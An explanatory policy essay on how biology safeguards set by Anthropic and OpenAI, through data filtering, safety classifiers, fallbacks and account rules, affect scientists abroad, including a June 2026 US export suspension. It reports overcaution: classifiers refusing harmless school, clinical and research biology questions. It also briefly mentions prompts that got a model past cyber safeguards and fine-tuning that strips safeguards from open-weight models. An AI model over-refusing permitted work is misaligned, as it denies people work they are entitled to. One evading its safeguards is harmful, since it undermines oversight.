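# How biology restrictions set by a few US AI companies affect researchers, clinicians and students worldwide

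## The objection and what it assumes

Developers of large AI models restrict the biology and chemistry information their models provide, because much of what helps a scientist make a vaccine could also help someone make a weapon. A few US companies make many of the most capable models, which people in most countries use. When one of these companies adopts a restriction, it therefore also limits what scientists, clinicians and students elsewhere can learn through AI. Critics object to this arrangement on the basis of several claims, which a reader can accept or reject separately.

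On the user forum of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a virologist in Taiwan described running into such a restriction in 2026. In the thread, titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the virologist wrote that OpenAI's service met their questions with a safety warning and that their university had no institutional account through which to apply for an exemption. Another post, apparently by the same person, says one of the blocked questions was whether cells infected with an enterovirus (the genus that includes poliovirus) change in acidity while the virus replicates. That question is about the physiology of an infected cell, not about a method. Nobody has verified the posts.

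A better documented case comes from Britain. A researcher and a colleague, Joshua Quick of the University of Birmingham, asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in a clinical sample (bede.im, *Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). Laboratories use saponin to remove the patient's DNA before sequencing the remaining microbes. Claude Opus 5.5, from the US company Anthropic, refused on biosecurity grounds. All the other models answered, including Anthropic's older Opus 5.

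### The terms

*Dual-use knowledge* serves both beneficial work, such as vaccine research, and harmful work, such as weapons development. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. *Hazard criteria* are a developer's written rules for deciding which topics or requests are too dangerous for a model to learn or answer. Anthropic calls one such set of rules a "constitution". *Uplift* is the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, beyond what they could do without it. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues want evaluators to consider what a model adds to existing technologies such as search engines. A model that only repeats what a search would find gives little uplift, even if the subject is alarming.

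Developers apply hazard criteria at different stages. *Pretraining data filtering* removes selected documents before training so that the model never learns their content, which means the developer cannot later make that knowledge available to users it trusts. A *safety classifier* is a smaller AI system that checks the requests and answers of a model that may well have the knowledge, and blocks or redirects those it judges hazardous. With a *fallback*, the company sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so the user gets an answer, though perhaps a weaker one. A *false positive* is a harmless request that the classifier flags. Some false positives are accidents, but Anthropic also describes deliberately blocking some content that is very probably benign, as a safety margin.

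*Verified access*, which companies also call trusted access, means looser restrictions for users whose identity, institution and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI offers it to "vetted organizations", according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's servers. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to add a classifier.

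A *biosecurity regime* is a country's laws, agent lists, licences and oversight bodies for dangerous biological materials and research. It applies to laboratories whether or not they use AI. A *low-resource setting* is a laboratory, clinic or school, in a rich or poor country, that is short of money, equipment, specialists or institutional support. *Locally set criteria* are hazard criteria that a country, region or institution writes or adjusts for its own users, possibly for a model built elsewhere. *Digital colonialism* is the claim that foreign companies' control of digital infrastructure reproduces features of colonial rule. The objection described below does not depend on that comparison.

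### The argument in six steps

1. A few US companies supply the most capable AI models.
2. Those companies write the hazard criteria for their models.
3. The criteria bind users abroad, who had no part in writing them.
4. Needs and risks differ between countries, so the costs of the criteria fall unevenly.
5. Whoever makes a rule owes the people who bear its costs either a say in it or a justification that they could accept.
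6. So the present arrangement is illegitimate, or should change.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical. Market data, company documents and records of refusals can support or refute them, although step 4 also requires a judgment about what counts as a burden. Step 5 is a moral claim, which data alone can't settle. Step 6, the conclusion, makes two claims: that the arrangement is illegitimate, meaning the companies have no standing to make such rules for foreigners at all, and that the rules ought to change. Someone could reject the first and still accept the second.

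### Who supplies the models and who uses them

The boldest evidence for step 1 on biological capability comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter. The company says that its Fable 5 model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. If so, a researcher who loses Fable 5's help cannot get the same help from another supplier. Supply is similarly concentrated in software. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) names three tools in its explanation of a 78% yearly rise in code uploads: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot.

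In the Birmingham comparison, by contrast, Quick gave 85% to the best reports from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight models from Chinese companies, and 75% to Claude Opus 5's. DeepSeek's report cost five cents. The comparison used only one question and one grader, so it cannot rank models in general, but it suggests that step 1 holds better for the hardest tasks than for routine ones, where a user may lose little by switching to another model.

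Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. The second-quarter figures in the table come from EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), except Ireland's, which comes from Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. The first-quarter figures come from Microsoft's report, except those for the African countries, which come from iAfrica.

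| Place | Share using generative AI | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 18.8% | second |
| Global North | 28.8% | second |
| Global South | 16.2% | second |
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | second |
| Singapore | 64.3% | second |
| Ireland | 49.9% | second |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | first |
| Taiwan | 31.8% | first |
| United States | 31.3% | first |
| South Africa | 23.1% | first |
| Egypt | 14.8% | first |
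| Nigeria | 10.1% | first |

The United States ranked 21st, one place below Taiwan. Because the United States has about 4% of the world's people, these shares imply that fewer than one in ten generative AI users live there.

These figures do not show how many of the others use American models, because Microsoft counts every company's products. Most people in China do not use American models. The Decoder, drawing on Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), reports that DeepSeek has 89% of the Chinese market and is used two to four times as much in Africa as elsewhere. The country estimates are rough because Microsoft scales them up from usage data on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

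### Who writes the criteria, and whom they bind

Step 2 has better support. Anthropic itself decided to rewrite the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026, after taking comments from experts inside and outside the company. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes the safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary and without a common standard. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University likewise says that without expert-backed guidance on which training data are risky, some developers "make their best guess" and leave viral data out.

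The products differ accordingly. *BioTIER* (2026) tested how 52 models handle dangerous biological questions and found that their refusal rates spanned more than 90 percentage points. Some of that spread may reflect poor enforcement rather than different rules. A forum post, *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, describes this variation from a user's perspective.

The hazard criteria "bind" users, as step 3 puts it, much as a supplier's terms of sale do, more tightly when there are fewer comparable suppliers. No law obliges the virologist in Taiwan to use ChatGPT, and the virologist writes of having to switch to other services. Most Americans had no part in writing the criteria either. In the same forum thread, a doctoral student of immunology in the United States, also on a personal account, complains that half of the work is limited and that there is no way to apply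 as an individual. If foreigners have a special grievance, it must come from something else, most plausibly that the student can vote for a legislature with power over OpenAI and the virologist cannot.

Single stories can support step 4 the least, because it compares countries. Differences between countries can also support either looser or stricter criteria. A laboratory in a country where a disease is endemic has more reason to ask about the pathogen, but its government may be less able to contain an accident, which would be an argument for stricter criteria there.

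Step 5 can be met by giving the people affected either a say or a justification they could accept. Democratic theorists call the demand for a say the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some part in making it. The demand for an acceptable justification belongs to contractualist ethics. A company could meet it without giving anyone a vote, by publishing reasons that those who lose out could not reasonably reject. Anthropic does publish reasons, chiefly that misuse could be catastrophic.

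A sceptic will answer that a firm declining to provide a service is not governing anybody, just as a publisher owes its foreign readers no seat on the editorial board. The strength of this objection depends on what alternatives people have, so the moral premise relies on step 1 more than it first appears. Step 5 also applies to people whom the critics tend to leave out. A pandemic that began with a misused model would kill people in many countries, and they too would have been harmed by a rule, because it was too lax.

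### Three complaints that people run together

Some critics object that the criteria are wrong, some that companies apply them unequally, and some that the wrong people set them. The virologist's question about acidity can show how these objections differ.

If an international panel with Taiwanese members had written OpenAI's criteria and barred every question about viral replication, for professors at Harvard as well as for anyone in Taipei, the criteria would be wrong because they would block harmless questions about physiology. But the right people would have set them, and they would apply equally to everyone. If the panel's criteria plainly allowed the question but the classifier flagged it more often in Chinese than in English, the only fault would be in how OpenAI applied the criteria. If OpenAI's own staff had written sensible criteria and every user who asked the question got an answer,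 the virologist could complain only that a company in San Francisco had made the decision and could reverse it next week without asking anyone in Taiwan.

There is evidence that some criteria, or the classifiers that enforce them, are wrong. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's classifier, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests, although the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The size of the drop suggests that much of the earlier blocking resulted from releasing the model early rather than from caution itself. *BioTIER* supports this interpretation, since most of the 52 models it tested answered the large majority of harmless questions. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for detecting both needless refusals and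 missed risks. It combines 61 routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 fictional ones that conceal a biosecurity problem.

The argument that the restrictions apply unequally rests mainly on who can get verified access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers", but offers relief only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A contract is weak evidence of competence or good intentions, and poorer universities are less likely to have one. Uncertainty about the rules adds to the difficulty. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research*, a user named csernab believed that Trusted Access was available only in the United States. Those who replied pointed to the application form but did not settle whether this was true.

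A more precise classifier would resolve the complaint about wrong criteria, and wider verification would resolve much of the complaint about unequal treatment. Neither change would give anyone outside the company a part in the decision. The full six-step objection is fundamentally about who decides, and the other two complaints mostly serve as evidence that the decisions have harmful effects.

### Losing knowledge and losing assistance

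A chatbot's refusal does not make published information unavailable. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected screenshots that users posted in July 2026 of Fable 5 refusing to answer questions about school biology that any pupil could look up. The Birmingham prompt also asked for a summary of published research. After Opus 5.5 refused, Quick, an expert on the subject, could still have read the papers on saponin himself. He lost assistance with synthesizing them, which the other models did in 3 to 27 minutes. Even pretraining data filtering, which does remove knowledge from a model, leaves the information available in textbooks.

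This weakens any claim that the companies are censoring science, but it does not make the loss small, because good assistance involves more than finding published information. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, Claude went from underperforming world-class experts to comfortably exceeding them within a year on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in which the experts answered only questions within their own specialities. The Belfer Center observes that language models can substitute for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people otherwise acquire over decades in the lab. A researcher can learn from a textbook that a reaction needs a high salt concentration, but not which of nine steps probably went wrong in their own failed experiment.

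The objection is strongest where people have no expert colleagues and an AI subscription is the only expert advice they can afford. When a classifier blocks a request, someone in a well-staffed department can ask a colleague, but someone without that option may have to abandon the inquiry, even if they have the right book. EFE reports that learning and acquiring new skills stand out among the uses of AI in the Global South, while searches for information and recommendations predominate in the North. Those categories cover every subject, so they are weak evidence about biology in particular, but they fit the idea that users with fewer alternatives rely more on models for teaching.

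The restrictions are hard to dismiss because a model helps most when the user has no expert to ask. A model that can replace a missing colleague for a student in a small laboratory can do the same for a novice who means harm, and a classifier may be unable to tell them apart from the wording of a single question.

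## How a restriction reaches users in other countries

Data filtering, safety classifiers and company account rules differ in whether the developer can vary them by country and whether a user with a good reason can get an exception. These restrictions may look much the same to a user in Nairobi or Taipei, because in each case the answer is missing or weaker than it could be.

### Filtering the training data

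Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse hazardous requests. This works poorly for open-weight models because anyone can download one and train it further, and a few hundred steps have generally been enough to undo the safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues therefore tested whether a model that had never been trained on hazardous material would be harder to retrain for harmful use. The team came from EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

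Their filter first searches every training document for key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected as examples of hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks. The filter can send the rest to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 examples, some of them labelled by experts. The classifier estimates how likely each document is to be hazardous, and the filter drops those that score above a threshold.

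A word list alone cannot distinguish a paper on weapons from a paper on food poisoning. The team made a strict filter that used only the word list, and a milder one that added the classifier for the last phase of training, when the training data includes more instructional and specialist text. In that phase, the strict filter discarded 9.36% of the documents and the milder one 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of what the word list had flagged, and if its classifications were correct, the strict filter removed those documents unnecessarily. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. Users never see this kind of mistake, because a model trained without material on a subject may simply answer badly, whereas a safety classifier that wrongly flags a question at least leaves a trace.

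The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about dual-use biology whose questions are themselves harmless. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, against 25% for random guessing, so the team also used stricter versions. One version presents each answer to the model separately and scores the model on which answer it gives the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

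The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. They withstood 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after training could.

O'Brien and colleagues measured little of how filtering affects legitimate biologists. They used high-school and college questions to check that harmless biology survived, and left out questions on virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the hazard test. That was a reasonable way to test a safeguard, but a clinical virologist would care most about the omitted questions. The hazard test also covers things that a student of gene therapy needs to know. One sample question is about which viral vector (a virus that researchers adapt to carry genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells.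 A filtered model's failure on that question counts as a success for the safeguard, but it also makes the model less useful to the student.

The hazard test is also limited because it measures factual recall, while a person carrying out a dangerous project would need other kinds of help, such as interpreting images or using laboratory software. The team also didn't train the models to hold conversations, so these results can't be used to estimate how much worse a filtered chatbot would serve a working scientist.

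The filtering classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that training took, and the whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Any company that can afford to train a large model can afford to filter its data, and several have said that they do. In 2025, however, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these companies had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. A scientist, in the US or elsewhere, who gets a poor answer about a virus therefore cannot tell whether the developer removed the subject from the training data or the model is just bad at it.

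A developer cannot vary the filter by country without training a separate model for each one. The gap is in the model's parameters, so it affects everyone who uses the hosted service or downloads a copy. It might vary only by language, since a list of English terms will not catch a paper in Portuguese. *Deep Ignorance* mentions the multilingual web among the known difficulties of filtering. If a filtered model did learn more from Portuguese sources, the difference would be unintended.

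A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers may be able to restore some of the missing knowledge for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and put them to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, because it supplied information they had not learned in training. The team suggests that a company could keep dual-use documents in a separate database and let the model consult them only when it serves trusted users. However, the team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Working out why an experiment failed draws on many papers and on experience that no abstract contains, so a database would probably restore less of that ability.

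Some developers may not want users to be able to supply the filtered information in a prompt. The team also tried circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It made the filtered models bad at the same questions even when the prompt contained the answer. A virologist who pasted a paper from their own library into such a model would get little help with it.

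Filtering also affects models that work on biological sequences instead of text. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, and its partners trained a model called Evo 2 (2025) on DNA from across the tree of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to make the model less useful to someone designing a human pathogen. This also excluded viruses that do not infect people, such as cassava mosaic viruses, which damage a staple crop in much of Africa. The model has the same gap for plant virologists in California as for those in Uganda, where cassava is a much more important crop.

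### Checking requests as they arrive

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety classifier blocked almost every biology request. Anthropic chose this deliberately, because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. Users in other fields got the model sooner, but people with biology questions could rarely use it to answer them, regardless of where they lived.

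HLTH (2026), a health-industry publication, reported at the launch that flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. By August they went to Opus 5. The harm a false positive does to a user therefore depends on how much better Fable 5 is than the model that takes over. The difference may be negligible for a school question about photosynthesis, but a user with a hard problem in protein chemistry may want Fable 5 only because of it.

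Anthropic's staff apply the classifier's constitution by producing training examples that follow its rules and training the classifier on them. A new rule therefore has no effect until Anthropic has made new examples, retrained the classifier and tested it, including against users who disguise their requests. The August 2026 revision took several weeks. If Anthropic wanted looser rules on dengue for countries where the disease is endemic, it would presumably have to repeat this process and then maintain an additional classifier. That would be inconvenient, but far easier than training another model.

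Anthropic intends the classifier to block clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests and those within a safety margin. The August revision narrowed that margin, so Fable 5 now interprets laboratory results, explains symptoms and teaches biology with far fewer interruptions, and helps healthcare professionals with more of their clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

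The 85% fall in biology fallbacks is a poor guide to what any particular user gained, because it is an average over all kinds of biology request and starts from a version that blocked nearly everything. Someone who asks about a blood test may hardly notice the classifier any more, while a virologist may notice no change because the revision didn't alter how the classifier treats virology. The company's figure also doesn't show whether users in one country gained more than users in another, which would depend on what people in each place ask.

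Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Similar work today would be toxicology, so Fable 5 would presumably pass a research group's requests to Opus 5. Anthropic accepts that such work is beneficial, but argues that a sophisticated attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the August loosening a careful bet, which seems fair for everyday questions. Anthropic has not yet loosened the restrictions on professional research, and has offered verification instead.

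Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but for biology it emphasised a new access programme for vetted scientists. IntuitionLabs, which sells software to life-science companies, said the fallback to Opus 5 was still in place. It advised researchers to record which model answered each request and to repeat any analysis that matters. This is sensible, because a long analysis could otherwise combine the work of two models of different ability.

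Comparing Fable 5.2, the newest version, with Mythos 5.2 gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of multi-step scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The small difference of 0.7 percentage points suggests that the safeguards rarely interfere with scientific computing in general.

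In a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common early step in making a drug, Anthropic reports a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and no score for Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 scores 82.6% on the same test with its safeguards off. Without Fable's safeguards, the newest model is therefore only slightly better at this task than the cheaper Opus 5.5 is without its own. A researcher's access may depend more on what the classifier permits than on which model they can afford.

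In late August Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would be limited to Opus-class models for now. These weaker models also have restrictions. Opus 5.5 then refused the Birmingham question about saponin, which Opus 5 had answered, so a scientist who accepts an Opus model as a substitute can lose an answer by updating to a newer one.

Anthropic describes the classifier as judging content, so a virology question should be treated the same way whether it comes from Kinshasa or Boston. The classifier could still perform unevenly between languages if its training examples were mostly in English. Anthropic already runs the same models with looser safeguards for customers it has verified, and it could in principle vary them by country in the same way. It can also change them quickly. The August revision loosened the near-total block after about two months, and Anthropic could tighten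 the classifier again just as fast.

### Deciding by account

Account rules are the only one of these mechanisms in which companies openly distinguish between countries. The broadest of these rules block all use, whether or not it involves biology. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, and in 2025 neither list included China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September of that year Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. A biotechnology firm in Singapore, a supported country, can therefore be ineligible because its parent is in Shanghai. In China, where DeepSeek dominates the market, the practical loss may be modest for routine work.

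In supported countries, the cost of a subscription can also keep scientists out, and Anthropic has tried to lower it. In August 2026 it offered 10,000 seats to scientists around the world for a year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. Applicants must be principal investigators (scientists who lead a laboratory) or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit research institution, and can then add other members of their laboratory. Laboratories that need more can apply for credits of up to $50,000 per project. These credits are open to any researcher, but applications go through a biosecurity assessment by Anthropic.

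A principal investigator in Ghana could pass Anthropic's check and receive free seats for the whole laboratory, but Fable would still block professional biology. The check establishes that someone is a scientist, and Anthropic does not consider that enough reason to allow access to dual-use subjects.

Anthropic has a separate scheme for life-science professionals, the Life Sciences Verification Program. It describes the programme as giving them access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work". The company developed its biology access with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. At the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment soon, and IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only at that stage. With Mythos 5.2, Anthropic invites life-science researchers to apply, while it gives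 access to the model itself to vetted organizations.

The terms of access can unintentionally exclude some users. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. A hospital in a country that restricts the export of patient records might be unable to accept that, even if its staff are trustworthy. Anthropic is preparing an arrangement in which the data stay in the customer's own cloud storage, which would help institutions that have such storage. Approved customers in every country face the same starting prices for Mythos 5.2, $8 for each million tokens they send and $40 for each million the model writes, which are harder to afford for institutions with smaller budgets. Approval can also lapse for reasons outside the customer's control, as when US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June 2026.

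OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research. OpenAI limited access to organizations in the United States at launch in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organizations elsewhere in June. The initial limit may explain why csernab, on OpenAI's forum, believed trusted access was only for Americans.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the current rules. An organization with an Enterprise or Business agreement can apply through an authorized representative, who verifies the organization, describes the research and intended use, and submits the application. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and pricing before the model is switched on. The organization then chooses which of its members may use it. A subscription alone does not give access, and neither does a university email address, because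 approval for one laboratory does not extend to other departments.

OpenAI divides approved organizations into two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It uses the Rosalind 5.5 model, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and includes a more capable model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which a limited set of organizations can use. An organization in the Discovery tier needs a further review to move up.

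The tiers do not mention nationality, but OpenAI describes an academic route only for US universities. A laboratory at a US university without an Enterprise agreement can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes free seats. Suppose two virologists run similar small laboratories, one in Ohio and one in Taipei, and neither university has an agreement with OpenAI. The one in Ohio can apply through the academic plan, but the one in Taipei must first get the university or the laboratory into an Enterprise or Business agreement, and then apply as an institutional customer at institutional prices. This resembles the complaint of the virologist in Taiwan whose university had no institutional account.

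OpenAI may have practical reasons for the difference. Staff in San Francisco can check an American university more easily than a foreign one, and complimentary seats cost money. Neither reason implies that foreign laboratories are more dangerous, and OpenAI would be unlikely to accept applications from foreign organizations on commercial terms if it thought they were. In the academic route, nationality therefore seems to affect access without any stated judgment about risk, and OpenAI could extend the route to other countries without changing its hazard criteria.

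Both companies' rules disadvantage individuals. OpenAI grants access to GPT-Rosalind to organizations, which then add people, so an independent researcher or a doctoral student whose supervisor is not interested cannot get access on their own. The American student who complained on the forum was right about this, and a student abroad has the same problem and fewer institutions to turn to. Anthropic's programme is for "life science professionals", which excludes most students.

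AI companies have an obvious reason to work through institutions: a university may have a biosafety committee, locked laboratories and an emergency contact, while an AI company has no inspectors of its own in countries such as Nigeria or Peru. For its earlier special access programme, OpenAI says it considers biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use, and those controls belong more to an institution than to a person. This is a good reason to check an institution's controls, but a much weaker reason to require a commercial agreement first.

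An approved customer cannot lend out its access either. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind to internal work by authorized personnel and forbids customers to share credentials or offer the model to outsiders through their own products or services. A well-funded institute in London, for example, could not build a GPT-Rosalind help desk for partner laboratories in Malawi and Zambia. The ban makes sense for security, because OpenAI would otherwise not know who was using the model, but it also rules out one of the cheaper ways to reach institutions too small to apply on their own.

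These mechanisms act together, so a permissive classifier does not help someone in a country where the company offers no accounts. Users who meet a restriction will often not know which mechanism caused it, so they will not know whether to rephrase the question, apply for approval or look for another model.

| Mechanism | Who decides | Does it vary by country? | Can the developer reverse it or make an exception? |
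|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | The developer, when it prepares the training data | No. Every copy of the model has the same gap. | Only by further training at considerable cost, or in part by giving trusted users a separate database |
| Safety classifier with fallback | The developer, through written rules and the examples it trains the classifier on | Not by design in Fable 5's case, though it could, and accuracy may differ between languages | Yes. Anthropic revised Fable 5's classifier within about two months and loosens safeguards for verified customers. |
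| Account rules | The developer, within limits that the US government sets | Yes, through supported-country lists, ownership rules and OpenAI's academic route for US universities | Yes, by changing the eligibility rules or approving an applicant. It can also withdraw access. |

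## How far the US government shapes the restrictions

Anthropic wrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, which is consistent with step 2 of the objection, that the companies write the hazard criteria for their models. But in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw the model from every foreign user. If US officials have that much influence, critics who address only the companies may be asking the wrong people to justify the restrictions.

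The restrictions differ in who can lift them. A *company rule* is one a company adopts for its own reasons and can drop when it likes. A *government order* binds the company by law, so only the government or a court can remove it. A *joint rule* is a company rule designed with a government. The company could lawfully change it alone, but would risk damaging its relations with the officials who helped design it.

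Anthropic's near-total block on biology in Fable 5 at launch, the looser version of August, and OpenAI's exceptions for selected institutions are all company rules. The government can still influence such rules through what it tells companies about threats. Anthropic defended its block by citing the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

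### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

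The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost the models as well. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a Brazilian researcher in Boston from the American at the next bench, so the company shut off both models for everybody. If the order had named countries instead of restricting access by nationality, Anthropic could have used its existing lists of where it offers its services.

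The government's concern was cybersecurity. Its letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result. If the result is right, foreigners could still get the dangerous capabilities the order denied them from other models, including one from a supplier that US officials do not control.

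Biologists lost less from the suspension than most users did, because Fable 5 was already passing almost all their biology questions to Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect. A virologist abroad therefore lost Fable's help with programming or statistics but almost no help with virology. The suspension shows how much foreign users depend on decisions made in Washington, but the order did not set hazard criteria for biology.

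The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 (quoted in Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). DW reported that these partners were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July.

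Anthropic made concessions in return. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) cites Lutnick, via Reuters, as saying the company agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic also worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests than before. When the government order ended, a restriction developed jointly by the company and the government replaced it, and the extra false positives affected Fable users in every country.

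### Who kept access

During the suspension, Science|Business, a news service on European research policy, cited a Bloomberg report that the US government and selected US companies still had access to Mythos, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been shut out. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, also relying on Bloomberg, reports more specifically that some Glasswing organizations could still use Mythos Preview, an earlier version. The directive covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so those organizations needed no exemption, and the directive alone does not explain why ENISA had no access.

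The difference in treatment is better documented from 26 June. Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organizations in more than fifteen countries, but the government let only US organizations return to Mythos 5. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, American and foreign. The government therefore helped decide which foreign organizations could use the model even after export law stopped requiring a licence.

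### How European scientists reacted

On 18 June, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, French research minister Philippe Baptiste said that restrictions on such a tool could affect French research. He gave the example of mathematics, where colleagues had told him they were cut off from the leading US models. That fits the order's effect, since Fable 5 had no comparable block on mathematics.

Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, expected foreigners to regain access because a permanent ban would ruin US AI companies financially. The government lifted the controls within days. Salathé was more worried that these companies would start checking every customer for their best models, as banks do. He thought most European scientists would pass, but that a laboratory might be refused because it had a Chinese postgraduate or did research that the US government disliked.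 He called the result "a sort of class division of researchers". This was a prediction, and he cited no laboratory that had lost access this way. But the programmes through which biologists now apply for looser safeguards check customers much as he described, and Anthropic already refuses companies with majority Chinese ownership.

Other researchers who spoke to Science|Business disagreed about how damaging a shutdown would be. Bengüsu Özcan of the Arq Foundation, a think tank in Brussels, said that specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, need far less computing power than the leading language models. She said European supercomputers could train such tools, and that good data matter more than computing power. She added that assistants that search the literature, propose hypotheses and run analyses sometimes depend on US models. Antoine Bosselut of EPFL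 saw little alternative to US models for those assistants at present. Mattias Björnmalm, head of the university association CESAER, thought abandoning US models would be an overreaction, though he and others want European institutions to build their own.

These scientists were worried about losing a supplier. Better hazard criteria would not reduce that risk, since the government could just as easily withdraw a model whose criteria were perfect.

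### Biology access designed with the government

Joint rules matter more for biology than the June order did. Anthropic describes the programme that opens Mythos-class models to life scientists as a partnership with the US government. "Partnership" could mean that officials commented on a draft, tested the safeguards, or approve individual applicants. The difference would matter to a scientist in Kenya whom the programme turned down, because a company can reconsider a commercial judgment more easily than a security objection from its own government.

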